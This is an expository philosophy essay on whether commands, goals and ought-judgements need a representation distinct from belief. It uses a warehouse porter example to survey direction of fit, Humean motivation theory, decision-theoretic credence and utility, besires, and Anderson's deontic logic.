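# Do goals, commands and "ought" judgements need a representation distinct from belief?

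## What the question is: beliefs, goals and commands

An agent that acts on purpose has to keep track of how things are and what to do about them. Philosophers call the states that track how things are beliefs. They have no single word for the states that track what to do, which include desires, intentions, plans, goals, accepted orders and at least some moral judgements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* similarly divides states of mind into two broad groups, cognitive (such as believing, suspecting and expecting) and conative (such as desiring, wishing and hoping).

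The dispute is over whether goals, commands and "ought" judgements need a representation distinct from belief. An order or a goal might be a belief with an unusual subject matter, or a belief working together with a desire. Or an agent might have to hold it in some other way and under other rules. Moral philosophers, logicians and decision theorists have all worked on versions of this question, mostly without much reference to one another. It also matters in practice to anyone who builds an artificial agent and must decide where to put its goals and instructions. Here, "directive" means any content that sets out what to do, whether it is a command, a goal, a plan or a norm, and however the agent stores it.

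### The porter and Box 7

A foreman tells a porter, "Leave no box in the store room." The porter knows that Box 7 is a box, and he concludes, "Do not leave Box 7 there."

The middle step is clearly a belief. He thinks that Box 7 is a box, and he would be wrong if "Box 7" turned out to be the label on a filing cabinet. It is harder to say what he stored when he heard the order. He may have stored the foreman's sentence more or less word for word, or the belief that the foreman told him to leave no box there. He may have judged that he ought to clear the room, or come to want it clear, or decided to clear it. In ordinary cases several of these are probably true of him at once, so the differences are easy to miss. They are easier to see in unusual cases. A porter who resigned that morning can believe that the foreman gave the order and do nothing about it, and a porter who never heard the order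 may want the room empty because he keeps tripping over the boxes.

The porter's conclusion is also hard to explain if he stored only a belief about what the foreman said. That belief does not strictly imply that the foreman said anything about Box 7, which the foreman never mentioned and may not know exists. Hansen makes the related point in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* that a hearer who uses the information in an order to infer more information has not yet inferred an order. Hansen traces the porter's reasoning to a 1913 essay by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that a conclusion in the command mood needs at least one premise in the command mood. If Poincaré was right, the porter could not have inferred a command to move a box from facts about boxes alone.

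### Imperatives, norms, desires and intentions

Some of the things the porter might have stored are sentences. An imperative is a sentence in the command mood, such as "Leave no box in the store room." A deontic statement is a declarative sentence about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, such as "Porters are obliged to clear the store room by six." The two are easy to confuse because people also give orders with declaratives. When the foreman says "You must clear the store room", he is giving an order, but an inspector who has just read the rule book can use the same words to report one. Hansen remarks that writers on deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, have been unsure which of these two uses they are studying for almost all of the field's fifty-odd years.

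A norm is a rule in force in some group, such as the warehouse's fire rule that store rooms stay clear overnight. The rule can be in force even if the porter has never heard of it, so it is not a sentence he remembers or a state of his mind.

An ought-judgement is the state of judging that someone ought to do something. Without being ordered to, the porter can judge that he ought to clear the room because a colleague will otherwise fall over the boxes. To have a desire is to want something to be so, as he may want to be home by seven. "Desire" has a narrow sense and a wide one, and arguments about motivation often depend on which is meant. In the narrow sense, desire contrasts with duty, as when people say they got up early despite a strong desire to stay in bed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, uses the wide sense, which covers whatever motivates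 an agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror, love and the agent's picture of the person he wants to be. In this sense, a porter who dislikes the job and clears the room purely from duty still desires to clear it.

The porter has an intention once he has settled on doing something, such as carrying Box 7 down after lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes intention as involving a commitment that even the strongest desire lacks, a feature Michael Bratman in particular has emphasised. Donald Davidson at first tried to do without a separate state. In 1963 he analysed acting with an intention as acting from a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, together with a belief that this act is of that kind. He later saw that this analysis did not account well for intentions about the future. At nine o'clock the porter already intends to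 move Box 7 after lunch, but there is not yet an action for the attitude and belief to explain.

### Truth-aptness and direction of fit

Beliefs can be true or false. On the usual view imperatives cannot, and it would be odd to answer "Leave no box in the store room" with "That's false." Hansen calls this the apparent consensus among philosophers and notes that its defenders can cite Aristotle, who held that requests are neither true nor false. Deontic statements are harder to classify because they have the grammar of ordinary assertions. Kalinowski argued that people do treat sentences about moral and legal norms as true or false, as when they say it is true that the law prohibits slander. Hansen replies that this confuses truth with validity, meaning a society's recognition of the norm. Even Kalinowski did not extend his claim to imperatives in the strict sense.

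An order that succeeds is therefore called "satisfied" rather than "true". A directive is satisfied when the thing it calls for comes about, so the foreman's order is satisfied once the store room is free of boxes. Satisfaction and truth both involve a match between some content and the world, but they differ in what should change when there is a mismatch.

The standard illustration comes from section 32 of Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might end up identical. But if the man's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake, Anscombe wrote, is "not in the list but in the man's performance", and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake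 is in the record, and changing the word corrects it. The contrast holds whether the man wrote his list himself, so that it expresses his intention, or his wife gave it to him, so that it functions as an order.

This contrast is now called direction of fit. A belief that does not match the world calls for a change of belief, while a desire or command that does not match it calls for a change in the world. If the porter thinks the store room is empty and then finds Box 7 in it, he should stop thinking it is empty. If he has accepted the order and finds Box 7 there, he should move the box.

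Attempts to turn this into a definition have gone less well. John Searle spoke of a belief's "responsibility" to match the world, and Platts of whether the mental state or the world "should" change to fit the other. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, objects that there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit somebody's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Humberstone tried to define direction of fit through second-order intentions. On his account, a believer intends not to believe a thing if it is false, and someone who wants a thing intends that it come about, given that he wants it. But people can be alienated from their own desires and have no such intention. The account also explains direction of fit in terms of intentions, which already have a direction of fit themselves.

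Michael Smith dropped the "should" and defined the contrast by how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Frost gives counterexamples to both claims. Someone who wants the car to be red now, and sees that it is not, may give up that desire because it is too late. Someone with long-standing trust in a friend may go on believing in the friend's innocence against all appearances.

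Frost concludes that direction of fit is a hopeless idea and that Anscombe did not hold it. Anscombe wrote of intentions and orders, and Searle and Platts later brought in desires. On Frost's reading, she was comparing a kind of mental state, belief, with a kind of event, the performance of an action, each with its own standard of correctness. Frost may well be right about Anscombe. But the counterexamples damage the definitions of direction of fit more than the contrast itself, because the shopper and the detective plainly have to correct their mistakes in different ways. The counterexamples should also make us cautious about some philosophers' quick argument that no state can have both directions of fit, and that therefore no belief can move anyone to act by itself.

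Evidence from grammar supports the same conclusion. *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports* (Grano, 2026) examines Moltmann's test, which is based on the words people use for success. A belief or an assumption can be "correct", meaning that its content is true. A request can be "fulfilled" or "violated" and an intention "realized", but calling a request "correct" would not be a claim about whether its content is true. The test classifies many attitudes clearly, even awkward ones like supposing something for the sake of argument, but it has trouble with hoping, pretending and dreaming. In English, "believe" takes a "that" clause but not "for … to", while "want" takes "for … to" but not "that". "Hope" takes either, so Pat can hope that her son is a doctor or hope for her son to be one. Grano assigns hope both directions of fit, and thinks that pretending and dreaming may require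 either a more serious change to the definition or a broader account of how grammar and direction of fit are linked. These cases do not eliminate the distinction between the two groups, but they make it risky to assume that every attitude belongs to exactly one of them.

### Belief and desire in numbers

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, treats both belief and desire as matters of degree. A degree of belief is called a credence and is measured as a probability. Suppose the porter's credence is 0.6 that Box 7 is in the store room, 0.2 that it is on the loading dock and 0.2 that it is in the van. He looks at the dock and sees that the box is not there. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, his new credences are his old probabilities conditional on what he has learned. He discards the 0.2 for the dock and rescales the rest to add up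 to 1, which gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the store room and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the van.

Utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome. Suppose climbing to the store room has utility 8 if the box is there and −4 if it is in the van and he has climbed the stairs for nothing. Staying put has utility −8 if the box is in the store room and 0 if it is in the van. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by credence. For climbing it is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−4) = 5, and for staying it is 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 0 = −6, so he climbs. Looking at the dock changed his credences but not the four utilities.

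In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utilities and credences both apply to propositions, or ways the world might be. Credences in mutually exclusive propositions add up, but utilities do not. Before he looked, the porter had credence 0.4 that the box was on the dock or in the van, which was the sum of his credences in the two possibilities. But if he would be pleased to degree 5 to learn that it was on the dock, and equally pleased to learn that it was in the van, then learning that it was in one or the other has utility 5 for him, not 10. Richard Jeffrey's theory of desirability, a measure of how good a proposition would be as news, builds on this point.

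### Four meanings of "distinct"

The claim that directives need a representation distinct from belief can mean at least four things:

1. A distinct attitude. The agent takes up the same content, for instance that no box remains in the store room, in a different way. He wants it or intends it instead of believing it.
2. A distinct kind of content. What he holds when he holds a directive is not the sort of thing that anyone could believe. It might be an act to perform, as opposed to a state of affairs.
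3. A distinct logic. The rules for what follows from directives, or for combining and revising them, differ from the rules for beliefs.
4. A distinct store or channel. Somewhere in the agent's machinery there is a separate place or a marking that tells directives apart from information.

People who accept one of these often reject another. R. M. Hare held that an imperative and the matching statement share a "descriptor", which gives the state of affairs, and differ only in a "dictor", which marks it as a command or a statement. He thought most inference runs from descriptor to descriptor, so he saw no need for a special logic of commands. On this view, commands and statements differ in how a speaker puts a content forward, and by extension in the attitude a hearer takes to it, but not in their content or logic. Decision theory also treats credence and utility as distinct attitudes to the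 same propositions, but it has different rules for each.

The case for distinct content is strongest for intention. Michael Thompson and others argue that intending to do something is more basic than intending that something be so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I intend to go home" is hard to turn into a "that" clause without losing meaning, because "I intend that I will be going home" suggests indifference to arriving, and "I intend that I will have got home" suggests indifference to how one gets there, which might be on a stretcher. Davis and Ferrero instead take intending *that* as basic. One can reply for them that the speaker intends that he will get home by going home.

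Hansen accepts that imperatives cannot be true or false, and denies that they have a logic. This is one way out of Jørgensen's dilemma, which is that inference seems to require statements that can be true or false, yet commands seem to figure in inferences. On Hansen's account, the porter reasoning about Box 7 uses ordinary descriptive logic to work out what is obligatory under the orders already in force.

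Whether goals and beliefs are stored separately is a different question from whether they follow different rules. The warehouse could write its orders on red cards and its stock records on white ones, and a clerk could still apply the same rules of inference to both. Or the porter could copy everything into one notebook and tell orders from records only by their wording, yet follow different rules when correcting each. So a proof that desires and credences follow different arithmetic would not show that a machine has to store its goals separately, and finding that a machine works better with a separate place for instructions would not settle whether commands have their own logic.

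Four positions have dominated the debate over what the porter stored. On the Humean view, action needs both a belief and a desire, neither is a kind of the other, and the two together are enough. A second view treats norms and commands as a kind of fact, so accepting a directive means believing something about what is required. Defenders of a logic of imperatives hold that commands have their own logical relations, which can be explained by satisfaction or some other substitute for truth. On the planning view, accepting a directive means being in a plan state, an attitude that settles what to do and is neither a belief about what is so nor a mere wish.

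## The view that belief and desire are enough

Humeans think the porter's desires and his beliefs about the foreman, the order and the boxes are enough to explain why he got Box 7 out of the store room. On this view, a directive does need an attitude distinct from belief, namely desire, but it does not need a special kind of content or a special logic.

### Hume and Davidson

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume rejected the common idea that reason and passion fight for control of us and that a virtuous person lets reason win. Sinhababu opens a modern defence of Hume's view by quoting his line: "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". By "passions" Hume meant roughly desires and emotions. *Hume's Theory of Motivation* quotes a passage in which he wrote that when we expect pain or pleasure from an object,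 we feel aversion or attraction, which moves us to avoid the object or embrace it. For example, a porter who learns that a stair is loose will step over it if he would rather not fall, but if he does not care about falling, the belief alone will not move him to do so.

Hume could also explain why we call some desires unreasonable. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, borrows a case from Bernard Williams in which a man wants to drink what he thinks is gin and tonic but is actually gin and petrol. We would say he shouldn't want to drink it. According to Hume, the mistake is his belief about the drink, and we criticise the desire only because it came from that belief.

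The view got its modern form in Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson analysed acting with an intention as acting from a favourable attitude, which he called a "pro attitude", and a matching belief. He called the pair a primary reason. Pro attitudes include wants and urges, but also moral views, aesthetic principles, social conventions and private goals, so far as we can interpret these as attitudes towards actions. They need not involve any judgement that the action is a good idea. Davidson wrote that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing that it would be worth doing.

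Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action. In his example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. The driver had a reason to raise his arm, but he might have raised it for a different reason, such as to wave to a friend. Something must distinguish acting on a reason from merely having it, and Davidson saw no clear candidate other than ordinary causation.

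A matching belief and desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, discusses an example from Davidson's later work. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson's account therefore has to add that the belief and desire cause the action "in the right way", and it is hard to say what the right way is. This problem concerns how the two states combine, and does not obviously require another state.

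### Smith's argument

Davidson supported his account mainly with examples. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tried to prove that a desire has to be present whenever someone acts for a reason. He meant motivating reasons, which explain what a person does, as opposed to normative reasons, which bear on what the person should do. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, illustrates the difference with a man standing on another person's foot. The man has a normative reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying there is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts. Smith's thesis was that a motivating reason always consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action would bring it about.

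His argument, which he restated in *Reason and Desire*, has three premises:

1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. Only desires are states that the world is supposed to fit.

It follows that having a motivating reason involves having a desire.

Smith linked motives to goals because explanations by motive are explanations by purpose. If the porter's motive for climbing the stairs is to fetch Box 7, then fetching Box 7 is his goal. Goals are related to the world by their direction of fit. When a goal does not match the world, that is grounds for changing the world rather than the goal, so Smith concluded that beliefs are by nature the wrong sort of state to embody a goal.

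The claim that only desires have the right direction of fit is the most vulnerable of the three, because hopes, wishes and intentions seem to have it too. According to Holton, Smith did not regard this as a deep objection and would replace "desire" with Davidson's "pro attitude". Holton points out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a pro attitude, the Humean theory is true by definition and uninformative. If pro attitudes have some further feature in common, we have to check whether a state with that feature motivates every action, and Holton thinks this is far from obvious. He mentions Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. We would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Intentions are another problem, because we control them in a way that we don't control desires, and defenders of the planning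 view, such as Bratman, treat them as a separate kind of state.

Smith's argument is also compatible with the view that we can work out what to want by reason alone. A rational person who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will come to believe that *q*, but we would not call the first two beliefs his motives for the third. In the same way, Smith argued, the belief that a colleague needs help might lead a rational person to want to help. The belief would explain the new desire without being a motive for it. Sinhababu defends a stronger theory, on which reasoning can change what we desire only if it already has a desire among its premises. The two theories differ over a porter who starts out indifferent to the foreman. Smith's argument allows him to reason from the facts about the order to a wish to carry it out. On Sinhababu's theory, he could do this only if he already wanted something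 that the order was relevant to.

Some philosophers reject both versions and hold that certain beliefs can move us by themselves. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith's paper of the same year, argues that he neither identified the central issue between Humeans and anti-Humeans nor settled it in the Humeans' favor.

### Two roles in decision theory

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, describes decision theory as a theory of two roles, a belief-type role and a desire-type role, which together make an action rational. In Jeffrey's version, the desirability of a proposition *A* is

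V(*A*) = Σ P(*w* | *A*) × u(*w*)

Here *w* is a complete way the world might be, u(*w*) is how much the agent wants the world to be that way, and P(*w* | *A*) is the agent's credence in *w* supposing *A* is true. Like expected utility, V(*A*) is an average weighted by credence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the credences have to be conditional on *A* because otherwise any improbable proposition would have a desirability close to zero. But a day off is attractive to the porter even if he is almost certain he won't get one.

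Nobody can list every complete way the world might be, so we group them into a few cases. Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, gives the formula in that form: V(*A*) = Σ V(*A* & *E*) × C(*E* | *A*), where C is credence and the cases *E* are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. For the porter who has looked at the loading dock, the two cases are that Box 7 is in the store room and that it is in the van. Whether he climbs the stairs is not evidence of where the box is, so his conditional credences are the 0.75 and 0.25 he already had. With the utilities from before, climbing has desirability 5 and staying put has −6, so he climbs.

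Now suppose a colleague tells him that she is fairly sure she saw Box 7 in the van, and his credence that it is in the store room drops to 0.1. The four utilities stay the same. Climbing now comes to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.8, and staying comes to 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.8, so he stays. (The two are equal when his credence is 0.2.)

Now suppose his credence is 0.75 again but his desires have changed. He resigned this morning and no longer cares whether the room is clear. Wherever the box is, staying is worth 0 to him and climbing is worth −4, because he would get nothing from it but the climb itself. The desirabilities are then 0 and −4, so he again stays.

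The two porters do the same thing for different reasons, and they would respond differently to new information. If the doubtful porter sees a photograph of Box 7 in the store room, he will climb the stairs, but the porter who has resigned can see the same photograph and stay where he is.

The separation is cleanest between credences and the basic utilities, u. An act's desirability depends on both, which is why climbing's desirability fell from 5 to −2.8 when only the porter's beliefs changed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point about someone who wants a hammer because he thinks it will help him hang a picture. In this sense, much of what we ordinarily call desire is partly a product of belief.

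This helps the Humean only partly, because it shows that choice depends on two quantities that can vary independently, but not what sort of mental state supplies each of them. Williams notes that the formalism leaves open whether certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, might sometimes play the desire role. David Lewis offered a proof against one version of that idea. The lecture notes also describe a company's directors who ask which policy would best promote shareholder value. Their utility function comes from a stipulated goal and need not match what any individual director wants.

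### Obeying an order

If the Humeans are right, hearing the order gives the porter a belief that the foreman has told him to leave no box in the store room. This belief is about the foreman, and by itself it does not move the porter to act. He acts because he also has a desire that obeying would satisfy, such as the desire to keep his job, to please the foreman or simply to do as he is told.

We often can't tell from behaviour alone which desire someone acted on. Davidson noted that if James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, he may enjoy pleasing her or think it his duty. But different desires lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose that carrying Box 7 downstairs has a utility of −2 for a porter, and that being penalised for leaving it has a utility of −10. If his credence that the foreman will check is 0.5, leaving the box has an expected utility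 of −5, so he carries it. If the foreman goes on holiday and the credence drops to 0.1, leaving the box has an expected utility of −1, so he leaves it. A porter who assigns a utility of 6 to doing as he is told will carry the box in both cases, because carrying it gives him 6 − 2 = 4 and leaving it gives him at most 0.

On this view, a desire is always involved when someone follows an order, even though people explaining why they did so rarely mention one. They say "because the foreman told me to." Davidson had a good explanation for this, which is that we leave out whichever half of the primary reason, the desire or the belief, is obvious. A sailor who says he is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing does not need to add that he wants to stop it from backing. The porter doesn't have to feel anything either, since Smith treated desires as dispositions to act in certain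 ways given certain beliefs and argued that they need have no particular feel.

This account also offers a simple explanation of how the porter got from the order to Box 7. He believes that the foreman ordered him to leave no box in the store room. The order is satisfied only if no box is left there. Box 7 is a box, so the order is satisfied only if Box 7 goes. Each of these steps can be true or false, and ordinary logic is enough to connect them. The porter does not have to think that the foreman said anything about Box 7, and his conclusion is not in the command mood, so he does not break Poincaré's rule. His desire that the order be satisfied then leads him to remove Box 7. He desires that no box remain in the store room, which is a proposition he could equally have believed.

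The view must still explain how the porter gets from wanting the order satisfied, and seeing that this requires moving Box 7, to wanting to move it. Smith accepted that this step answers to a norm of practical reason that we cannot reduce to the norms for belief. *Motivation to the Means* (Finlay 2023) argues that the desire for the end is enough to explain the step, because being motivated towards the means is part of desiring an end. So when Humeans claim to need no new logic, they can mean that there are no new relations between propositions, but they may still need a rule for how desires lead to other desires.

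Humeans can treat ought-judgements the same way as orders. The porter believes that he ought to clear the room, and he wants to do what he ought to do. Smith (1989) describes one explanation of why such beliefs and desires so often occur together: moral education gives many people both moral beliefs and, "entirely contingently", a desire to act on them.

### The person who judges and is unmoved

Suppose the porter sincerely judges that he ought to clear the room but has no inclination to do it, not even one outweighed by a stronger desire. If such a person is possible, an ought-judgement can be present without any motivation, and the Humean can readily explain this by saying that he has the belief but lacks the desire. Davidson's paint drinker is the opposite case, since he has the urge to drink paint without judging that he ought to.

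Some philosophers deny that the porter is possible. They would say that he is only reporting what other people call his duty, not judging that he ought to clear the room. Others say that he is possible but irrational, as Smith later did in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Holton summarises Smith's view, to judge an action good is to judge that one would desire to do it if one were fully rational. The unmoved porter then fails to want what he thinks he would want if he were fully rational. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, uses the name "practicality requirement" for the claim that anyone who makes such a judgement is either motivated or practically irrational, and argues that Smith's defence of it fails.

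Who wins this argument makes little difference to the question of how many states there are. If the porter can judge without being moved, even if only irrationally, then the judgement can occur without the motivation. This does support the Humean view, but with two limits. An unmoved person does not prove that a separate desire moves the rest of us, just as a damp match that fails to light does not prove that dry matches need an extra ingredient. Also, Davidson counted moral views among the pro attitudes, so a Humean who follows him may already have classed the ought-judgement with desires.

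Smith argued that no state can have both directions of fit. This was meant to rule out judgements that are beliefs and also move us, which philosophers sometimes call "besires". Holton replies that the argument confuses two contents. Someone who is moved by his belief that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. The same state could therefore have to fit the facts about what is wrong, while the world has to fit it by containing less racism. If Holton is right, Smith has not shown that besires are incoherent, though he can still argue that they explain nothing that beliefs and desires do not.

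### Sobel and Copp on direction of fit

Smith's argument depends on the contrast in direction of fit. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that nobody has explained this contrast without relying on the difference between belief and desire that it was supposed to explain.

They object to Smith's way of defining belief and desire by how each responds to perception. On his definition, a perception that not-*p* tends to remove a belief that *p* but not a desire that *p*. But saying that someone perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, so the definition of belief would already refer to belief. Smith avoided this by speaking of a perception *with the content* that not-*p*, which a person can have without trusting it. The definition then gives the wrong answer whenever she doesn't trust it. An experienced driver who sees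 what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

Sobel and Copp add cases in which a belief or desire doesn't respond to the background state as Smith's test predicts. Fred sees black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. By Smith's test, his confidence looks more like a wish. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning, so by the same test her desire that they do well looks more like a belief. Smith had suggested elsewhere that awkward desires might show up in a willingness to buy lottery tickets that offer the desired thing as a prize. Sobel and Copp answer that no lottery can award what Sue wants, which is for her team to beat its opponents in a real contest.

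They also consider letting the incoming state be a perception that the person takes as evidence for not-*p*, but to take something as evidence is already to believe something about it. Finally, they try leaving the incoming state unspecified, so that a belief that *p* is whatever some state with the content not-*p* would tend to drive out. This definition is too broad, because a new desire not to visit Paris would tend to drive out an intention to visit Paris, which is not a belief.

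One response is to define direction of fit by norms instead of behaviour. Smith's 1988 wording, on which a mismatch is "ground for" changing either the belief or the world, suggests this approach. Sobel and Copp think this fails too, because saying that a belief is correct only if it is true, while a desire can be perfectly proper when it is unsatisfied, assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction that the definition was meant to explain. They also think it gets the order of explanation backwards. On their view, beliefs should fit the evidence because of what beliefs are like, just as murder is wrong because of what murders are like.

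Before Sobel and Copp wrote, Humberstone had denied that Smith was trying to analyse belief, in which case circularity would not matter. Sobel and Copp think Smith was, since he said he was answering the question of what a desire is. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, accepts that the earlier accounts fail and defends a new normative one. Milliken (2008), in *In a Fitter Direction*, would give up the direction-of-fit metaphor because it leaves out how complicated the roles of belief and desire are.

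The most promising reply for the Humean is probably one that Sobel and Copp leave open. They do not deny that beliefs and desires differ, and they suggest that each is a cluster of many roles, including different roles in inference. A Humean can define the two together by their joint roles, as decision theory does with credence and utility, so it is not a problem that each definition depends on the other. This preserves the distinction between belief and desire, but it does not make Smith's proof work. If a state counts as a desire because it has enough of a loose cluster of features, then knowing that it embodies a goal does not establish that it is a desire, and we can't rule out in advance a state with some features from each cluster.

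## The view that norms and commands are facts to be believed

If the Humeans are wrong to insist on a desire, the porter may need only beliefs. If "The store room ought to be clear" states a fact, he can believe it in the same way that he believes Box 7 is a box, and a directive is one more piece of information about the warehouse. Philosophers and linguists have defended versions of this idea for moral judgements, for obligations of every kind and for commands. The moral version has trouble explaining why such a belief would motivate anyone to act, and the version for commands has to explain why nobody can answer a command with "That's false."

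### Judgements that move by themselves

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that anyone who acts on purpose has a desire to do what he does, but denied that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, arise without any thinking. Others, which Nagel called motivated desires, come from thinking, as when someone looks into an empty refrigerator and then wants to go shopping. A Humean can accept the shopping case, since the desire to shop depends on hunger. But Nagel thought that considerations about our own future, or about other people, could produce a desire without the help of an earlier one. Suppose a porter who has just eaten packs a sandwich because he knows he will be hungry on the night shift. He does want to have food tonight, but on Nagel's view this is true only because what he knows has moved him to pack it. So even if Smith proved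 that a desire is present in every action, Nagel can agree and still say that the porter's belief explains why he packed the sandwich.

John McDowell made a similar claim about virtue in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). A kind porter sees that a colleague is likely to trip over some boxes and clears them away. For McDowell, a description of how the porter saw the situation fully explains why he did it. We credit him with a desire to help only because we can see that this view of things moved him. McDowell denied that a selfish porter, who could look at the same boxes and the same colleague and do nothing, sees the situation in the same way. The selfish porter may agree to every sentence about the boxes, but he does not fully appreciate what the danger to his colleague amounts to.

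The kind porter's perception looks like what J. E. J. Altham called a besire, which Smith thought incoherent. By Smith's test, a besire would have to tend both to disappear and to persist when the person perceives that not-*p*. *A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope as a counterexample. A man whose boss tells him he won't get a raise will stop believing he will get one, but he can go on hoping until he sees his next pay slip. The paper therefore loosens Smith's test, so that a state is belief-like if it tends to disappear in response to evidence against *p*, and desire-like if it tends to persist despite such evidence. A state can do both if it disappears when the evidence is conclusive but persists when the evidence is merely strong.

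The new test makes besires possible, but it may make them too common. The porter's ordinary belief that the van is in the yard will survive a colleague's doubtful remark but not a look out of the window that shows the van isn't there, and nobody would call that belief a desire. Hope is also a poor model for an ought-judgement. A person can hope for a raise without holding that one is coming, but someone who judges that he ought to clear the room holds that something is true.

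Smith's other objection is that any supposed besire is a belief and a desire that happen to occur together and can be separated. *A State of Besire* answers with the example of Vera and Alex, who each have a lottery ticket. Both would like to win, and both think they might but probably won't. Alex hopes to win and keeps planning what to buy, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up. This is a fair point against reducing hope to one belief and one desire, although a Humean could say that Alex merely dwells on the prospect more.

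The Humean has better cases for moral judgements. Suppose the kind porter becomes depressed. He still says that his colleague will trip, that this would be bad and that he ought to move the boxes, but he stays seated. He seems to have lost the motivation while keeping the belief. McDowell's defender can reply that depression has clouded the porter's view of the situation, which is sometimes a good description of depression. But if the porter answers every question about the boxes exactly as before, and our only evidence that he sees them differently is that he doesn't get up, then the claim that the right perception is enough to move people has become true by definition. Holton complains that pro attitudes explain nothing if anything that moves a person counts as one, and the same complaint applies here.

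The case of the depressed porter, like that of the unmoved one, doesn't prove that a healthy porter has two separate states. But to predict what both porters will do, an engineer or psychologist would have to track what each thinks he ought to do and whether thinking so currently moves him.

### Anderson's reduction

The logician Alan Ross Anderson showed in 1958 how to treat obligations as facts without deciding anything about motivation. He started from modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" (written □) and "possibly" (written ◇), and added one new sentence, V. In the version that Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, describes, V reports that some unspecified penalty or sanction applies. An act is obligatory if omitting it entails V, and forbidden if doing it entails V. With O for "it is obligatory that", F for "it is forbidden that" and P for "it is permitted that", the definitions are:

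- O*A* = □(¬*A* → V): necessarily, if not *A*, then V.
- F*A* = □(*A* → V): necessarily, if *A*, then V.
- P*A* = ◇(*A* ∧ ¬V): it is possible that *A* holds and V does not.

Anderson also assumed that V is avoidable (◇¬V), which implies that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Suppose O*A* holds, so that V is present wherever *A* fails. Some possible situation lacks V, so *A* must hold in that situation. *A* without V is therefore possible, which is P*A*.

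The porter's reasoning about Box 7 now requires only ordinary modal logic. Let *c* be "no box is in the store room" and *b* be "Box 7 is not in the store room".

1. □(¬*c* → V). The room ought to be clear of boxes.
2. □(*c* → *b*). Necessarily, if no box is in the room, Box 7 is not in it.
3. □(¬*b* → ¬*c*). This is line 2 turned round.
4. □(¬*b* → V). From lines 3 and 1: wherever Box 7 is in the room, the room is not clear, and wherever the room is not clear, there is a V.
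5. O*b*. Box 7 ought not to be in the store room, by the definition of O.

Every line can be true or false, so the porter can believe every line. He has used the general rule that □(*p* → *q*) and O*p* together give O*q*. *Solutions to Exercises from Session 2 and some new Puzzles*, a set of course materials on deontic logic, lists this rule among those for Anderson's system. The rule also lets him derive an obligation to post a letter or burn it from an obligation to post it, a result known as Ross's paradox.

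Line 2 depends on what "necessarily" means. Box 7 might have been a filing cabinet, so Anderson's necessity has to hold the actual facts about the stock fixed, but it also has to leave open what the porter will do. If it held everything fixed, "necessarily *A*" would mean only that *A* is in fact so. The assumption that V is avoidable would then mean that V is in fact absent, and O*A* would hold exactly when *A* does, so everything that happened would be obligatory and nothing else would be. Ernst Mally's earlier system, published in 1926, failed in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes the result as a collapse of what ought to be into what is the case.

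The course materials also list the theorem □*p* → O*p*, on which anything necessary is obligatory. It is obligatory, for example, that Box 7 either is or is not in the store room, because the alternative is impossible and an impossibility entails anything, including V. Anderson's 1967 version drops the rule that an impossibility entails anything. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) gives this version of O*A* as ¬*A* → V, where the arrow stands for relevant implication, a stricter "if … then" that requires a real connection between the two parts.

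It is harder to say what V means. If it means that someone gets punished, the definition gives wrong answers. If the porter leaves Box 7 where it is while the foreman is on holiday, he has disobeyed the order even though no penalty follows. The readings Lokhorst gives, "the violation" and "the bad thing", avoid this problem because leaving the box is a violation whether or not anyone notices. But a violation is a breach of some obligation, so the definition now relies on the idea it was supposed to explain. Anderson did eliminate a special logic of obligation, but he eliminated the notion of obligation only on readings of V that give wrong answers in cases like the porter's.

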